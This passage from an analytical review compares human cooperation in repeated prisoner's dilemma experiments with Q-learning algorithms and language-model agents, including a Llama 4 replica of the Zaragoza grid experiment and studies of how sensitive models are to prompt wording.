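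The algorithms trained in fixed pairs. The researchers then switched off learning and exploration and recorded another 1,000 rounds. They did this with 1,000 pairs for each version.

| Continuation probability | People, reward 32 | People, 40 | People, 48 | Algorithms, reward 32 | Algorithms, 40 | Algorithms, 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 8% | 21% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
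| 0.75 | 19% | 60% | 68% | 0% | 0.4% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 80% | 89% | 9% | 39% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% | 83% | 88% | 38% | 55% | 60% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in every version, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. The 41-point gap at 0.90 with a reward of 40 was not significant. The algorithms' cooperation rates in that version had a standard deviation of 45 points, so most pairs must have been close to either zero or full cooperation, and there were only six groups of people to compare them with.

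The result depends on how much the algorithms explore. When Kasberger and colleagues raised exploration fifty-fold, cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.95 rose to 85 percent with a reward of 40 and 91 percent with a reward of 48. These rates are slightly above the human averages, which include people's first attempts. Since the researchers measured the algorithms only after training, the fairer comparison is with experienced people, who cooperated more than these algorithms, at 93 percent in their last match in these two versions. Algorithms that explored as much but remembered two rounds cooperated more than experienced people, at 97 and 100 percent. In most of the less favourable versions, heavy exploration lowered cooperation further.

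*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that algorithms cooperate less than people when cooperation is very risky or is not an equilibrium, but gave no clear answer about overall levels of cooperation. The 2026 version keeps the first finding and adds that people tend to cooperate more on average, but still calls the comparison ambiguous where cooperation is easy to sustain.

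The algorithms' training also differed from the human experiment, in which people changed partners after each match. When the researchers trained algorithms in groups of ten with changing partners, the gap between human and algorithmic cooperation widened, and the algorithms' cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at a continuation probability of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48.

### The same incentives, different strategies

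People and algorithms respond to incentives in similar ways in these games. Their cooperation rates have a correlation of 0.87 across the twelve versions in the table, but people cooperated 54 percent of the time on average and algorithms only 25 percent.

The same caution applies to *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023), which tested whether a rule for predicting when Q-learners cooperate also works for people. The rule treats the share of players using Grim as the position of a ball on a hill, with full cooperation in the valley on one side and full defection in the valley on the other. The top of the hill is at the required level of trust from the New York table. Risk dominance depends only on where the top is. Schaefer's rule also depends on how far the ball would drop on each side, and predicts cooperation if the drop towards cooperation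 is large enough relative to the drop towards defection.

Schaefer applied this to 24 versions of the game that Dal Bó and Fréchette had collected from human experiments, using people's first choice in their seventh match. The correlation between human cooperation and the share of cooperative pairs of Q-learners was above 0.8. The new rule and risk dominance disagreed about only one version, in which fewer than half the people cooperated, as the new rule predicted. One case is not enough to show which rule is better.

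Schaefer counts a pair of algorithms as cooperative if the two return to cooperation after mutual defection and neither is exploited more than half the time, so this measure is also not a cooperation rate. A pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection counts as fully cooperative, but a pair playing Grim does not count as cooperative, although many people play Grim.

In Kasberger and colleagues' data, people and Q-learners differed more clearly in their strategies than in their average cooperation rates. In the four versions of the game most favourable to cooperation, Grim, tit-for-tat and their variants accounted for 83 to 95 percent of human play. Q-learners that stayed with one partner hardly ever learned Grim. Many learned win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov), which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round. Others learned to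 cooperate only after both had defected, which the researchers call win-shift, lose-shift. Two agents with this strategy alternate indefinitely between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

With a reward of 48, this odd strategy was the most common one at continuation probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, with shares of 56 and 64 percent. Kasberger and colleagues explain how it can arise. If two agents that always defect start with too high an estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection, they keep lowering it. Once it falls below their estimate for cooperating, they try cooperation. If both happen to do so at about the same time, each earns 48 and the new choice becomes established.

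A large population of such pairs would cooperate 50 percent of the time on average. The rate would be steady if the pairs were out of step and would jump between zero and 100 percent if they were in step. An average near the human level can therefore come from behaviour that the researchers did not find in people. The strategies that the algorithms learn depend on their training. In groups of ten with changing partners, the win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared and Grim became the main cooperative strategy, though the algorithms still rarely learned tit-for-tat.

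### Exploration, learning rate and chance

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, examined separately what makes such algorithms cooperate. They used an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, with a constant exploration rate and one round of memory. Only three strategies can be stable when both agents use them: constant defection, Grim, and win-stay, lose-shift. With Grim, a random defection usually ends cooperation for a long time, so only win-stay, lose-shift reliably supports cooperation.

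Exploration makes this strategy harder to sustain. With payoffs of 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for being exploited, Barfuss and Meylahn's formula gives these minimum values for δ, the weight on future payoffs:

| Exploration rate | Minimum δ |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.93 |

Agents will not necessarily learn a strategy just because it is stable. Barfuss and Meylahn next removed chance from learning by having agents learn from exact averages instead of individual rounds. At best, 40 to 50 percent of random starting estimates then led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

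When they restored randomness to the model, the share rose to more than 80 percent. They suggest that random fluctuations move agents away from constant defection and Grim more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift, so more and more pairs end up playing win-stay, lose-shift. Randomness therefore raises cooperation over time in this model, the opposite of its effect on the grids.

High exploration helped cooperation in some of Kasberger and colleagues' games. This does not contradict the table, because the agents' exploration in those games fades over time, so more of it means a longer search at the beginning. In Barfuss and Meylahn's model, exploration never stops and keeps disrupting what the agents have learned.

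### Twenty-five rounds or a million

People and algorithms learn on very different time scales:

| Players | Rounds |
| --- | --- |
| People on the Madrid grid, first decline | about 25 |
| Students in New York, whole session | about 120 to 160 |
| People in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, whole session | about 180 on average |
| Barfuss and Meylahn's agents, learning in batches | about 100,000 |
| Barfuss and Meylahn's agents, learning every round | about 1,000,000 |
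| Schaefer's Q-learners | 1,000,000 per game |
| Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners | until 100 million rounds pass without a change of strategy, or 1 billion in total |

The last row gives a stopping rule, so it overstates how long most of those algorithms needed. But even a million rounds would take the New York students about 300 days without a break. In Barfuss and Meylahn's main simulations, the agents that learned in batches updated their strategies only once every 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, so they would have learned nothing in the 47 rounds of the first Madrid game.

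Kasberger and colleagues state that their results do not describe behaviour during learning, but their exploration schedule roughly determines how much the algorithms cooperate in the early rounds. In the main set-up, the chance of a random choice in round t is e^(−0.000521t), which is still 98.7 percent in round 25. The expected cooperation rate therefore stays between 49 and 51 percent for the first 25 rounds, whatever the payoffs. Even in games where the algorithms end up never cooperating, random choices alone keep the expected rate above 25 percent until about round 1,330 and above 5 percent until about round 4,400.

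Speeding up the exploration schedule to match people would leave the agents with almost nothing to learn from. For cooperation to fall to 30 percent by round 25, exploration would have to fade about 40 times faster. Random exploration would then test each of the eight estimates only about 0.5 times on average, compared with 20 times in the main set-up. Counting 40 rounds of training as one human round would not work either, because a match lasts 20 rounds on average at a continuation probability of 0.95, so the agents would be planning less than one human round ahead.

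Treating training as a substitute for the experience people bring to the laboratory, and comparing only what happens afterwards, cannot reproduce a decline that lasts 25 rounds if the agents have one round of memory and do not explore. A trained pair of such agents can be in only four situations, and each situation always leads to the same next one. Within four rounds the pair must return to a situation it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same cycle.

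Agreement on the final level is therefore weak evidence about an early decline. In Düsseldorf and Potsdam, with a continuation probability of 0.90 and a reward of 48, people cooperated 73 percent of the time in their first match and 99 percent in their last. Q-learners with heavy exploration reached 81 percent in the same game, but they started with random choices and needed many thousands of rounds. Their initial 50 percent is also a different kind of starting point from the 34 to 57 percent of New York students who cooperated in their first round, because the students had read the rules and had a lifetime of experience dealing with other people.

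## Language-model agents in a replica of the Zaragoza experiment

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, a large language model can play a game from written instructions without training on it. Researchers can therefore have it play the same 50 or so rounds as people and directly compare how cooperation changes over time. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did this with the Zaragoza experiment. With the model they selected out of nine, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the pupils. But the agents on the grid hardly differed from one another, and they did not respond to their neighbours the way people did.

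An earlier attempt to replicate a different experiment had not matched human behaviour even at the group level. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using groups of 8 or 25 agents and five runs per setting. In groups of 25, GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs and the number of neighbours. In groups of 8, their cooperation rose and fell in a two-round cycle that people did not show. GPT-4 agents responded more to the payoffs, but cooperated more with changing partners than with fixed ones, the reverse of the human result. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a human playing a prisoner's dilemma, so its answers may have reflected descriptions of the game in its training data.

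### How the replica worked

Two of the four researchers behind the Zaragoza replica had also worked on the original experiment. The team replaced each pupil on both networks with a language-model agent and kept the original payoffs. For the shuffled game, it reused the original sequence of connections.

In each round, the agents chose green to cooperate or brown to defect. The researchers used colours to make it less likely that a model would recognise the prisoner's dilemma. The first-round prompt contained the payoff table and examples from the pupils' tutorial. Later prompts gave the round number and the last choice and payoff of the agent and each neighbour. The agent replied with a colour and a short explanation.

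By this description, an agent's choice could depend only on the previous round and the round number. Unlike the pupils, an agent could not remember that a neighbour had defected ten times in a row. These agents are more like the fixed-rule players than the learners, so their cooperation can decline only if it starts above the level they can sustain.

The agents' instructions also differed from the pupils'. Both groups read that nobody expected them to behave in any particular way, but the agents' prompt also gave them the goal of earning as much as possible and described their neighbours as humans. Each pupil in Zaragoza had a randomly chosen pair of colours, whereas green meant cooperation for every agent. If a model picks green more often than brown for reasons unrelated to the game, this raises cooperation across the whole population. Random colours would cancel out such a bias. The researchers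 report no runs with the colours reversed.

### Choosing one model out of nine

The nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They came from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families and ranged from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to weaken the effects of alignment training.

On the grid, the models' cooperation curves differed widely even though the instructions were the same. Qwen3 32B cooperated the most, and the altered Llama models' curves differed from those of the originals. Llama 4 (llama4:16x17b) came closest to the pupils' curve, so the researchers used it for nearly all the later work.

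A match is less impressive when it is the best of nine. Suppose, for illustration, that the nine average cooperation rates were random numbers between 0 and 100 percent. The chance of at least one falling within 8 percentage points of the pupils' average would be 1 − 0.84⁹, or 79 percent. An early decline is less likely to arise by chance than a similar average, but the researchers still selected Llama 4 for its curve on the grid. The irregular network adds little as a second test because the pupils' curves on the two networks were nearly identical. The comparisons of individual behaviour are more informative because the researchers did not use them to choose the model.

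### Timing, level and stability of the group curve

The table compares Llama 4 agents with the pupils in all four conditions. The averages cover the whole game, and the error is the root mean squared error.

| Condition | Pupils' average | Agents' average | Error | Correlation of levels | Correlation of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.276 |
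| Irregular network, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 0.107 | 0.622 | 0.151 |
| Grid, shuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% | 0.089 | 0.583 | 0.214 |
| Irregular network, shuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% | 0.079 | 0.440 | 0.362 |

With fixed neighbours, the agents reproduced the early decline, but probably not its pace. On the grid, the agents' and pupils' cooperation rates differed by an average of 8.3 percentage points per round, ignoring the direction of the difference. Their overall averages differed by nearly as much, 7.7 points, so the agents must have cooperated less than the pupils in nearly every round. The researchers note that the curves were closer in later rounds. The gap was therefore widest early on, so the agents' cooperation either started too low or fell too fast. We would expect a fast fall from agents that remember one round, since cooperation also drops too quickly under the fixed rules fitted to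 people.

The agents' cooperation level is low but well above zero and similar on both networks, as it was among the pupils. Over the whole game, it is 8 or 9 percentage points lower than the pupils' level. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues see little bias in the average level because a measure they call the implied long-run mean differs by at most 0.004 between agents and pupils. But they calculated this measure from round-to-round changes, so the difference is in the average change per round. On the grid, that difference is 0.002, which adds up to about 10 percentage points over 50 rounds.

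A flat line at the pupils' average would have had a smaller error than the agents. The mean squared error is the squared gap between the two curves' averages plus the variance of the difference between the curves. On the grid, the root-mean-square error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.077, so this variance was 0.098² − 0.077², or about 0.0037. With a correlation of 0.612, it must be at least 1 − 0.612² = 0.63 times the variance of the pupils' curve. The standard deviation of the pupils' curve, which is also the flat line's error, is therefore at most about 0.077. For the irregular network, the limit is about 0.07. The evidence for a human-like decline therefore comes from the shape of the agents' curve and its correlation with the pupils' curve, not from the size of the error.

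After the decline, the agents' cooperation stayed roughly level but fluctuated more than the pupils'. Both populations had the same number of players, so that cannot explain the difference. Agents must have tended to switch in the same rounds, perhaps because hundreds of copies of one model react alike when conditions change. The weak correlations of round-to-round changes are only minor evidence that the agents fail to reproduce the pupils' behavior.

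The results were similar when the researchers repeated the games with fixed neighbours 20 times and averaged the curves, so one unlucky run does not explain them. The errors barely changed (0.099 on the grid and 0.105 on the irregular network), and the correlations of levels rose slightly, to 0.666 and 0.708.

The shuffled games are a less fair comparison. The pupils had already played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours before these games, and cooperated little from the first shuffled round. The researchers do not mention giving the agents such experience, so the agents probably began as newcomers. On the irregular network, the root mean squared error (0.079) is much larger than the average absolute gap (0.051), which happens when a few rounds have very large gaps. Newcomers who began by cooperating far more than the experienced pupils would produce this pattern. Researchers could remove this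 difference in experience by describing the earlier game to the agents before the shuffled one, or by comparing the agents with people who had only played with shuffled neighbours.

### Agents that were nearly all alike

A player's cooperation propensity is the share of all rounds in which that player cooperated. On the grid, its standard deviation was 17.0 percentage points among pupils and 6.9 among agents.

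Some spread arises by chance even among identical players. If every agent tossed the same biased coin in each of 51 rounds and cooperated 29.1 percent of the time, the standard deviation would be

√(0.291 × 0.709 / 51) = 0.064.

The agents' standard deviation of 6.9 points is barely above what chance alone would produce. After subtracting the part due to chance, lasting differences between agents have a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with about 16 among pupils. The 625 Llama 4 agents on the grid were therefore nearly identical players.

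Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful assistants may have reduced the variety of their behaviour. The design offers a simpler explanation. On the grid, all agents had the same number of neighbours and the same instructions, and none could remember more than one round, so little could create lasting differences between them. On the irregular network, where agents had different numbers of neighbours, the standard deviation was 14.8 points, close to the pupils' 15.8. But if the agents differed because of their positions, the cause was different from that in the pupils, whose cooperation had no clear relation to how many neighbours they had.

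When the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, the results were similar and the spread was no wider. Qwen3 32B also produced narrower distributions than the pupils. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between language models and people, lists a market experiment in which the models' behaviour also varied less than people's.

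The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to compare whole distributions. For two groups of equal size, this is the average gap between players of the same rank when each group is ordered from least to most cooperative. A distance of 0.10 means that players of the same rank differ by 10 percentage points on average. As a baseline, the researchers simulated 10,000 populations of identical players who cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the pupils' average cooperation rate.

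| Condition | Agents | 80% agents, 20% random players | Identical coin-tossers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Irregular network, fixed | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.074 |
| Grid, shuffled | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Irregular network, shuffled | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.126 |

In three of the four conditions, the coin-tossers resembled the pupils more closely than the agents did. The coin-tossers had an advantage because the researchers set their average to match the pupils' average, while the agents' distances from the pupils include the error in the agents' average.

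The first row shows that the mixed population was about as far from the pupils (0.081) as the coin-tossers were (0.085), and the coin-tossers had no lasting differences between them. The paper wrongly concludes from the similarity of these distances that independent behaviour around a common average can largely explain the differences between pupils on the grid. If it could, the distance between pupils and coin-tossers would be close to zero. A distance of 0.085 is about what one gets by comparing two bell curves with the same average and standard deviations of 17 and 7 points.

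### A different response to neighbours

Unlike the pupils, the agents on the grid were no more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting. One can estimate this from how often they repeated their last choice. They did so in 57.9 percent of cases and switched in the other 42.1 percent. Over a long game, players stop cooperating about as often as they start, so each kind of switch accounts for about 21 percent. Since the agents cooperated in only 29.1 percent of rounds, they must have stopped after more than two-thirds of them. The same calculation for pupils, who repeated their choice 64.0 percent of the time, gives a very different result:

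| Approximate chance of cooperating next | After cooperating | After defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils on the grid | 51% | 28% |
| Agents on the grid | 28% | 30% |

The computer's automatic moves for slow pupils account for a little of this gap. Without them, the pupils would have repeated their choices about 61 percent of the time.

The agents responded to their neighbours, often more steeply than people and not in a straight line. On the grid, the chance that a pupil who had just cooperated would do so again rose only from 46 percent with no cooperating neighbours to 58 percent when all of them cooperated. The agents' rates typically differed from the pupils' by about 40 percentage points (an error of 0.397). In most situations, an agent that had just cooperated must therefore have been either very unlikely or very likely to do so again. The error was also large on the irregular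 network, at 0.355.

After defection, the errors were smaller, at 0.237 on the grid and 0.177 on the irregular network. But on the grid, the agents' response sloped upwards as more neighbours cooperated, whereas the pupils' sloped slightly downwards. The response curves were almost the same in all 20 runs, so chance cannot explain the mismatch.

Both ways of deciding can produce a low, steady cooperation rate. In an average round, about 130 of the 625 agents stopped cooperating and about as many started, while roughly 110 pupils switched each way. The group's cooperation curve shows only the net effect of these switches. Using the agents to predict what happens when a few committed cooperators join the grid would depend on how players respond to their neighbours, which Llama 4 did not reproduce correctly.

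### Replacing some agents with random players

Some pupils in the original experiment seemed to play without a stable strategy, or even at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues added random players. These players made up 20 percent of the population in their main illustration.

On the grid with fixed neighbours, this mixture followed the pupils' curve better, though its error was slightly larger. The distribution of propensities also moved closer to the human one, and players repeated their last choice 63.3 percent of the time, almost exactly the human rate. But the response after defection still sloped the wrong way. In the shuffled games, the correlation of levels fell on both networks, from 0.583 to 0.509 on the grid and from 0.440 to 0.325 on the irregular network.

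The correlation of round-to-round changes rose from 0.276 to 0.469, but this improvement is uncertain because, with 50 changes, such a correlation has a standard error of about 0.14. Three versions of the prompt without random players, which described the agent as a student, stated its gender, or did both, gave correlations between 0.276 and 0.384.

The researchers also tried other proportions on the grid:

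| Random players | Error of group curve | Distance between propensities | Error after cooperating | Error after defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.397 | 0.237 |
| 20% | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.255 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| 70% | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.135 |
| 90% | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.181 |

The error after cooperation keeps falling as more random players are added because pupils who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, whatever their neighbours did, as random players would. Measured against the straight lines fitted to the pupils' choices, a population of only random players would have an error of about 0.05 after cooperation, but about 0.23 after defection, nearly the same as for the agents alone. The population with the best errors would consist mostly of random players, so the errors don't measure how human-like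 the players were, and the table can't be used to estimate how many pupils played at random.

Adding random players also changed how the other agents behaved. Random players repeat their choice half the time, so for the 20 percent mixture to reach its overall rate of 63.3 percent, the agents must have repeated theirs about 67 percent of the time, up from 58 percent without random players. Part of the apparent gain in realism therefore came from agents reacting to unusual neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture does not remove the mismatch between how agents and people decide, so the agents lack more than noise.

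### Would other prompts or newer models do better?

The researchers varied the agents' backgrounds but otherwise used one prompt structure. They report that telling agents their neighbours were human "substantially affected the resulting behavior", but give no figures for runs without that statement. The match with the pupils may therefore depend on the prompt's wording as well as the model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested Llama 4 Scout, apparently the same model, in four other social dilemmas. In one of them, the model cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time, regardless of how much of the history its prompt contained. Although the set-up was different, this result suggests that a cooperation rate near 30 percent is not a fixed trait of the model.

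Longer histories would be the most useful change to test, because they would let agents develop lasting differences and hold a neighbour's past defections against them. If the agents still behaved alike, alignment training would be a more convincing explanation.

Other comparisons between language models and people have produced mixed results. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable overall conclusion. The small open models that Gao and Raffo tested in pairs generally cooperated more than people, whereas Llama 4 cooperated less than the pupils in three of the four Zaragoza conditions.

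The Zaragoza comparison has not included any frontier model, and no other team appears to have repeated it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between model generations, so the result for Llama 4 is a poor guide to newer models. In *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of social dilemmas, recent models consistently defected in single-round games, with or without step-by-step reasoning. If a population of models also defected in the first round on the grid, there would be no early decline in cooperation. But models may behave differently when they know that more rounds will follow, and testing this would require running the 51-round experiment with them.

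## Language-model agents playing in pairs

Human cooperation in long games between two fixed partners often recovers after an early dip, so a language model that cooperates steadily may resemble people more in pairs than on a grid. The small open models that researchers have tested in pairs mostly cooperate at a high and nearly constant rate, even when partners change, whereas people cooperate much less when partners change. Newer models are more sensitive to changing partners, but changing the layout of the same prompt can shift their cooperation rate by more than 70 percentage points.

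### One hundred rounds in Brussels

The main human benchmark is *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner’s dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), in which people in Brussels played 100 rounds in pairs with the Plön payoffs. Ninety-two players kept the same partner, and 96 got a new one every round. Players didn't know how many rounds there would be, and the screen showed only the previous round. On average, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 percent with changing ones.

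Of the 92 players in the first average, 30 mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly experienced mutual defection, and 32 had mixed experiences. If these groups cooperated in 95, 12 and 61 percent of rounds (invented numbers), the overall rate would be 56 percent, but the first two groups, about two-thirds of the players, would each be around 40 points away from it. A single pair of agents can therefore be far from the human average and still behave like many human pairs.

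Montero-Porras and colleagues found that players mostly explored during the first 25 rounds. Many pairs then settled into either cooperating or defecting together, so cooperation diverged between pairs instead of following a common downward curve. A few pairs changed much later. One explored for 25 rounds, defected together for 50, and cooperated in the last 25. When players changed partners, mutual defection was the most common experience, and players sorted into less distinct groups.

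### Five small models in the same game

Gao and Raffo tested five models with the same payoffs, again over 100 rounds. In the prompt, they called the choices blue and yellow and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and that it should maximise its total points. In the fixed-partner game, two copies of a model played each other. Both copies saw the full history of the game, whereas people saw only one round.

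| Players | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, changing partners | Course over the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | varied widely between players and over time |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | completely flat |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | high and nearly flat |
| Falcon 7B | above 87% | above 87% | high and nearly flat |
| Llama 3.1 8B | above people for most of the game | higher than with a fixed partner | ended near the human rate with a fixed partner |
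| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% | fluctuated most among the models |

Gao and Raffo graph the ten-round averages and describe the trends but don't list the values. In the fixed-partner game, Llama's cooperation rate approached the human rate, which suggests that it declined late, though human cooperation may also have risen. Phi was close to the human rate only in rounds 10 to 20 of that game and averaged half of it, so its cooperation may have fallen early and stayed low. That would resemble the human curve in games on a grid, but not what people usually do in pairs. With changing partners, Phi came close to the human rate around the middle of the game but averaged 50 percent overall, so it was probably well above the human rate at other times.

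Phi's cooperation rate with a fixed partner was 28.0 percent, half the human rate for that condition, though Gao and Raffo consider it relatively close to the human result. It almost exactly matches the human rate with changing partners. When partners changed, people cooperated about half as often, Phi and Llama cooperated more, and the other three models changed little or not at all.

Each result appears to come from a single game, since Gao and Raffo suggest repeated runs as future work. The payoffs give an idea of how much chance matters. Over 100 rounds, a player earns 100 points, minus one for each time it cooperates, plus three for each time its partner does. With a fixed partner, Phi earned 177 points and cooperated 28 times, so the other copy of Phi must have cooperated 35 times. The two copies differed by seven percentage points although they had the same instructions and played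 the same game.

### A partner without a memory

The shuffled condition differed from the human one in a more basic way, because the agent that had a memory always faced an agent without one. The agent with a memory knew that its opponent would change from round to round. In Brussels, all 96 players gained experience and carried it to their next partner.

An agent without a memory gets the same information every round, so its tendency to cooperate cannot change during the game. Among people, cooperation can fall because players react to each other's defections, but here only the agent with a memory could react. By the payoff calculation above, the Phi agent without a memory cooperated 66 times and the one with a memory 50 times.

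A partner with a fixed cooperation rate can keep cooperation artificially high. Suppose an agent cooperates with a probability of 0.8 times its partners' recent cooperation rate. In a population of such agents, cooperation would fall by a fifth each round and approach zero. Against a partner that cooperates at a fixed rate of 66 percent, the agent's cooperation would stay at 53 percent. A closer replica of the human experiment would shuffle partners within a population of agents that all have a memory.

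However, the design does not explain why Qwen, Gemma and Falcon cooperated so much. Defecting earns one more point than cooperating in every round, and a partner without a memory cannot retaliate. An agent that maximised its points, as instructed in the prompt, would have defected throughout.

### Similar averages from very different models

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used language models to repeat Dal Bó's experiment on games of known and random length. They ran four copies each of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the agents changed partners after every match. Some matches had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives the same average lengths.

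The study reports only average cooperation for each treatment, not rates by round, so it cannot show whether cooperation declined. The last two columns of the table below give the mean of the published rates for the two Claude models and for the other four models, respectively.

| Length of match | People | All six models | Claude models | Other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% | 31% | 9% |
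| Continuation probability 0 | 9% | 33% | 81% | 9% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% | 31% | 16% |
| Continuation probability 1/2 | 27% | 38% | 83% | 20% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% | 36% | 18% |
| Continuation probability 3/4 | 38% | 38% | 82% | 14% |

When each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, people and models both cooperated 38 percent of the time on average. But individual models' rates ranged from 1 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 percent for o1 to 66 percent for Claude 3.7 and 99 percent for Claude 3.5. Only GPT-4o, at 37 percent, was close to the human rate, and it cooperated more often (48 percent) when another round was less likely.

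The first two rows describe games with identical incentives, since a continuation probability of zero means the match ends after one round. People treated the two versions alike, but Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5 percent of the time in the first and always in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models react to language about future rounds even when no further round is possible. Raising the probability from 1/2 to 3/4 increased human cooperation by ten percentage points but barely changed the models' average.

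### The same persona in a different layout

Language models can also react strongly to changes that have nothing to do with the game. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds and varied how the prompt presented the same information. One test described the persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, in ordinary prose, a bulleted list or a small table. Separate tests varied the wording of the game and the format of the history, with 30 games per version.

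The same team published a fuller analysis in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). The figures below are changes in cooperation in percentage points. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona as bullet points instead of prose | −75.2 | −1.3 | −77.7 | −35.7 |
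| Persona as a table instead of prose | (−1.2) | −7.7 | −14.3 | −36.0 |
| Moral wording instead of game-theory terms | +19.3 | +2.2 | (+0.8) | (−9.0) |
| Wording about risk instead of game-theory terms | (+4.7) | −6.7 | +3.3 | (−7.5) |
| Largest gap between any two history formats | 6.2 | (1.0) | (2.7) | (13.8) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when its persona was written in prose and 23.0 percent when it was written as bullet points. The slight differences in wording between the two cannot be the main reason, because GPT-5.2 cooperated 97 percent of the time with a table that used nearly the same phrases as the bullet points. A researcher who tried only one layout could have reported either that GPT-5.2 cooperates almost unconditionally or that its cooperation rate is within the human range for a grid.

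Moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so the rate with the standard wording was at most 80.7 percent. Yet this test used the same prose persona that had produced 98.2 percent cooperation in the persona test. Something else in the set-up must therefore have changed cooperation by at least 17 points, about as much as the moral wording did.

These are averages over ten rounds, but the highest one still limits how much GPT-5.2's cooperation can have changed during the game. With the prose persona, it defected in only 1.8 percent of its choices. Even if all of those defections came in the last round, it would still have cooperated 82 percent of the time in that round. People in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues cooperated in at most 10 percent of last rounds when they knew the length of the match. GPT-5.2's curve was therefore nearly flat to the end, unlike the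 human one. With bullet points, the 23 percent average is consistent with either an early collapse or a constant low rate. Ye and colleagues plot the size of the persona effect by round, but not cooperation itself.

High cooperation between two copies of a model also does not show that the model is generally cooperative. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, playing against a program that always cooperated, earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose one. That is the largest possible difference, because exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points and mutual cooperation earns 3. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose. Yet two copies of GPT-5.2 with the same table persona cooperated almost constantly. The model cannot have inferred its opponent's strategy before the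 first round, so the instructions for the two settings probably differed too.

### A partner's last move and the chance of another round

*CoopEval* compares six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in one-off and repeated games. Each model played against every other model and itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents saw up to three earlier rounds, and another round followed with probability 0.8.

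With this game's payoffs, the average score per round is 1 plus the cooperation rate, so subtracting 1 from the published scores gives approximate cooperation rates. The models cooperated about 10 percent of the time in one-off games and 77 percent when they kept the same partner. When partners changed every round, the rate was 41 percent if agents could see what their new partner had done recently, and 36 percent if they could also see how that partner's earlier opponents had behaved. Like the people in Brussels, these models cooperated less with changing partners than with a fixed one, but most of Gao and Raffo's smaller models did not.

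When partners changed, the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time, across the games in the benchmark, against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet. Cooperation must therefore have fallen after the first round, whatever the mix of cooperating and defecting partners. This is an early decline, but matches lasted only about five rounds on average, which was too short to show whether a plateau followed.

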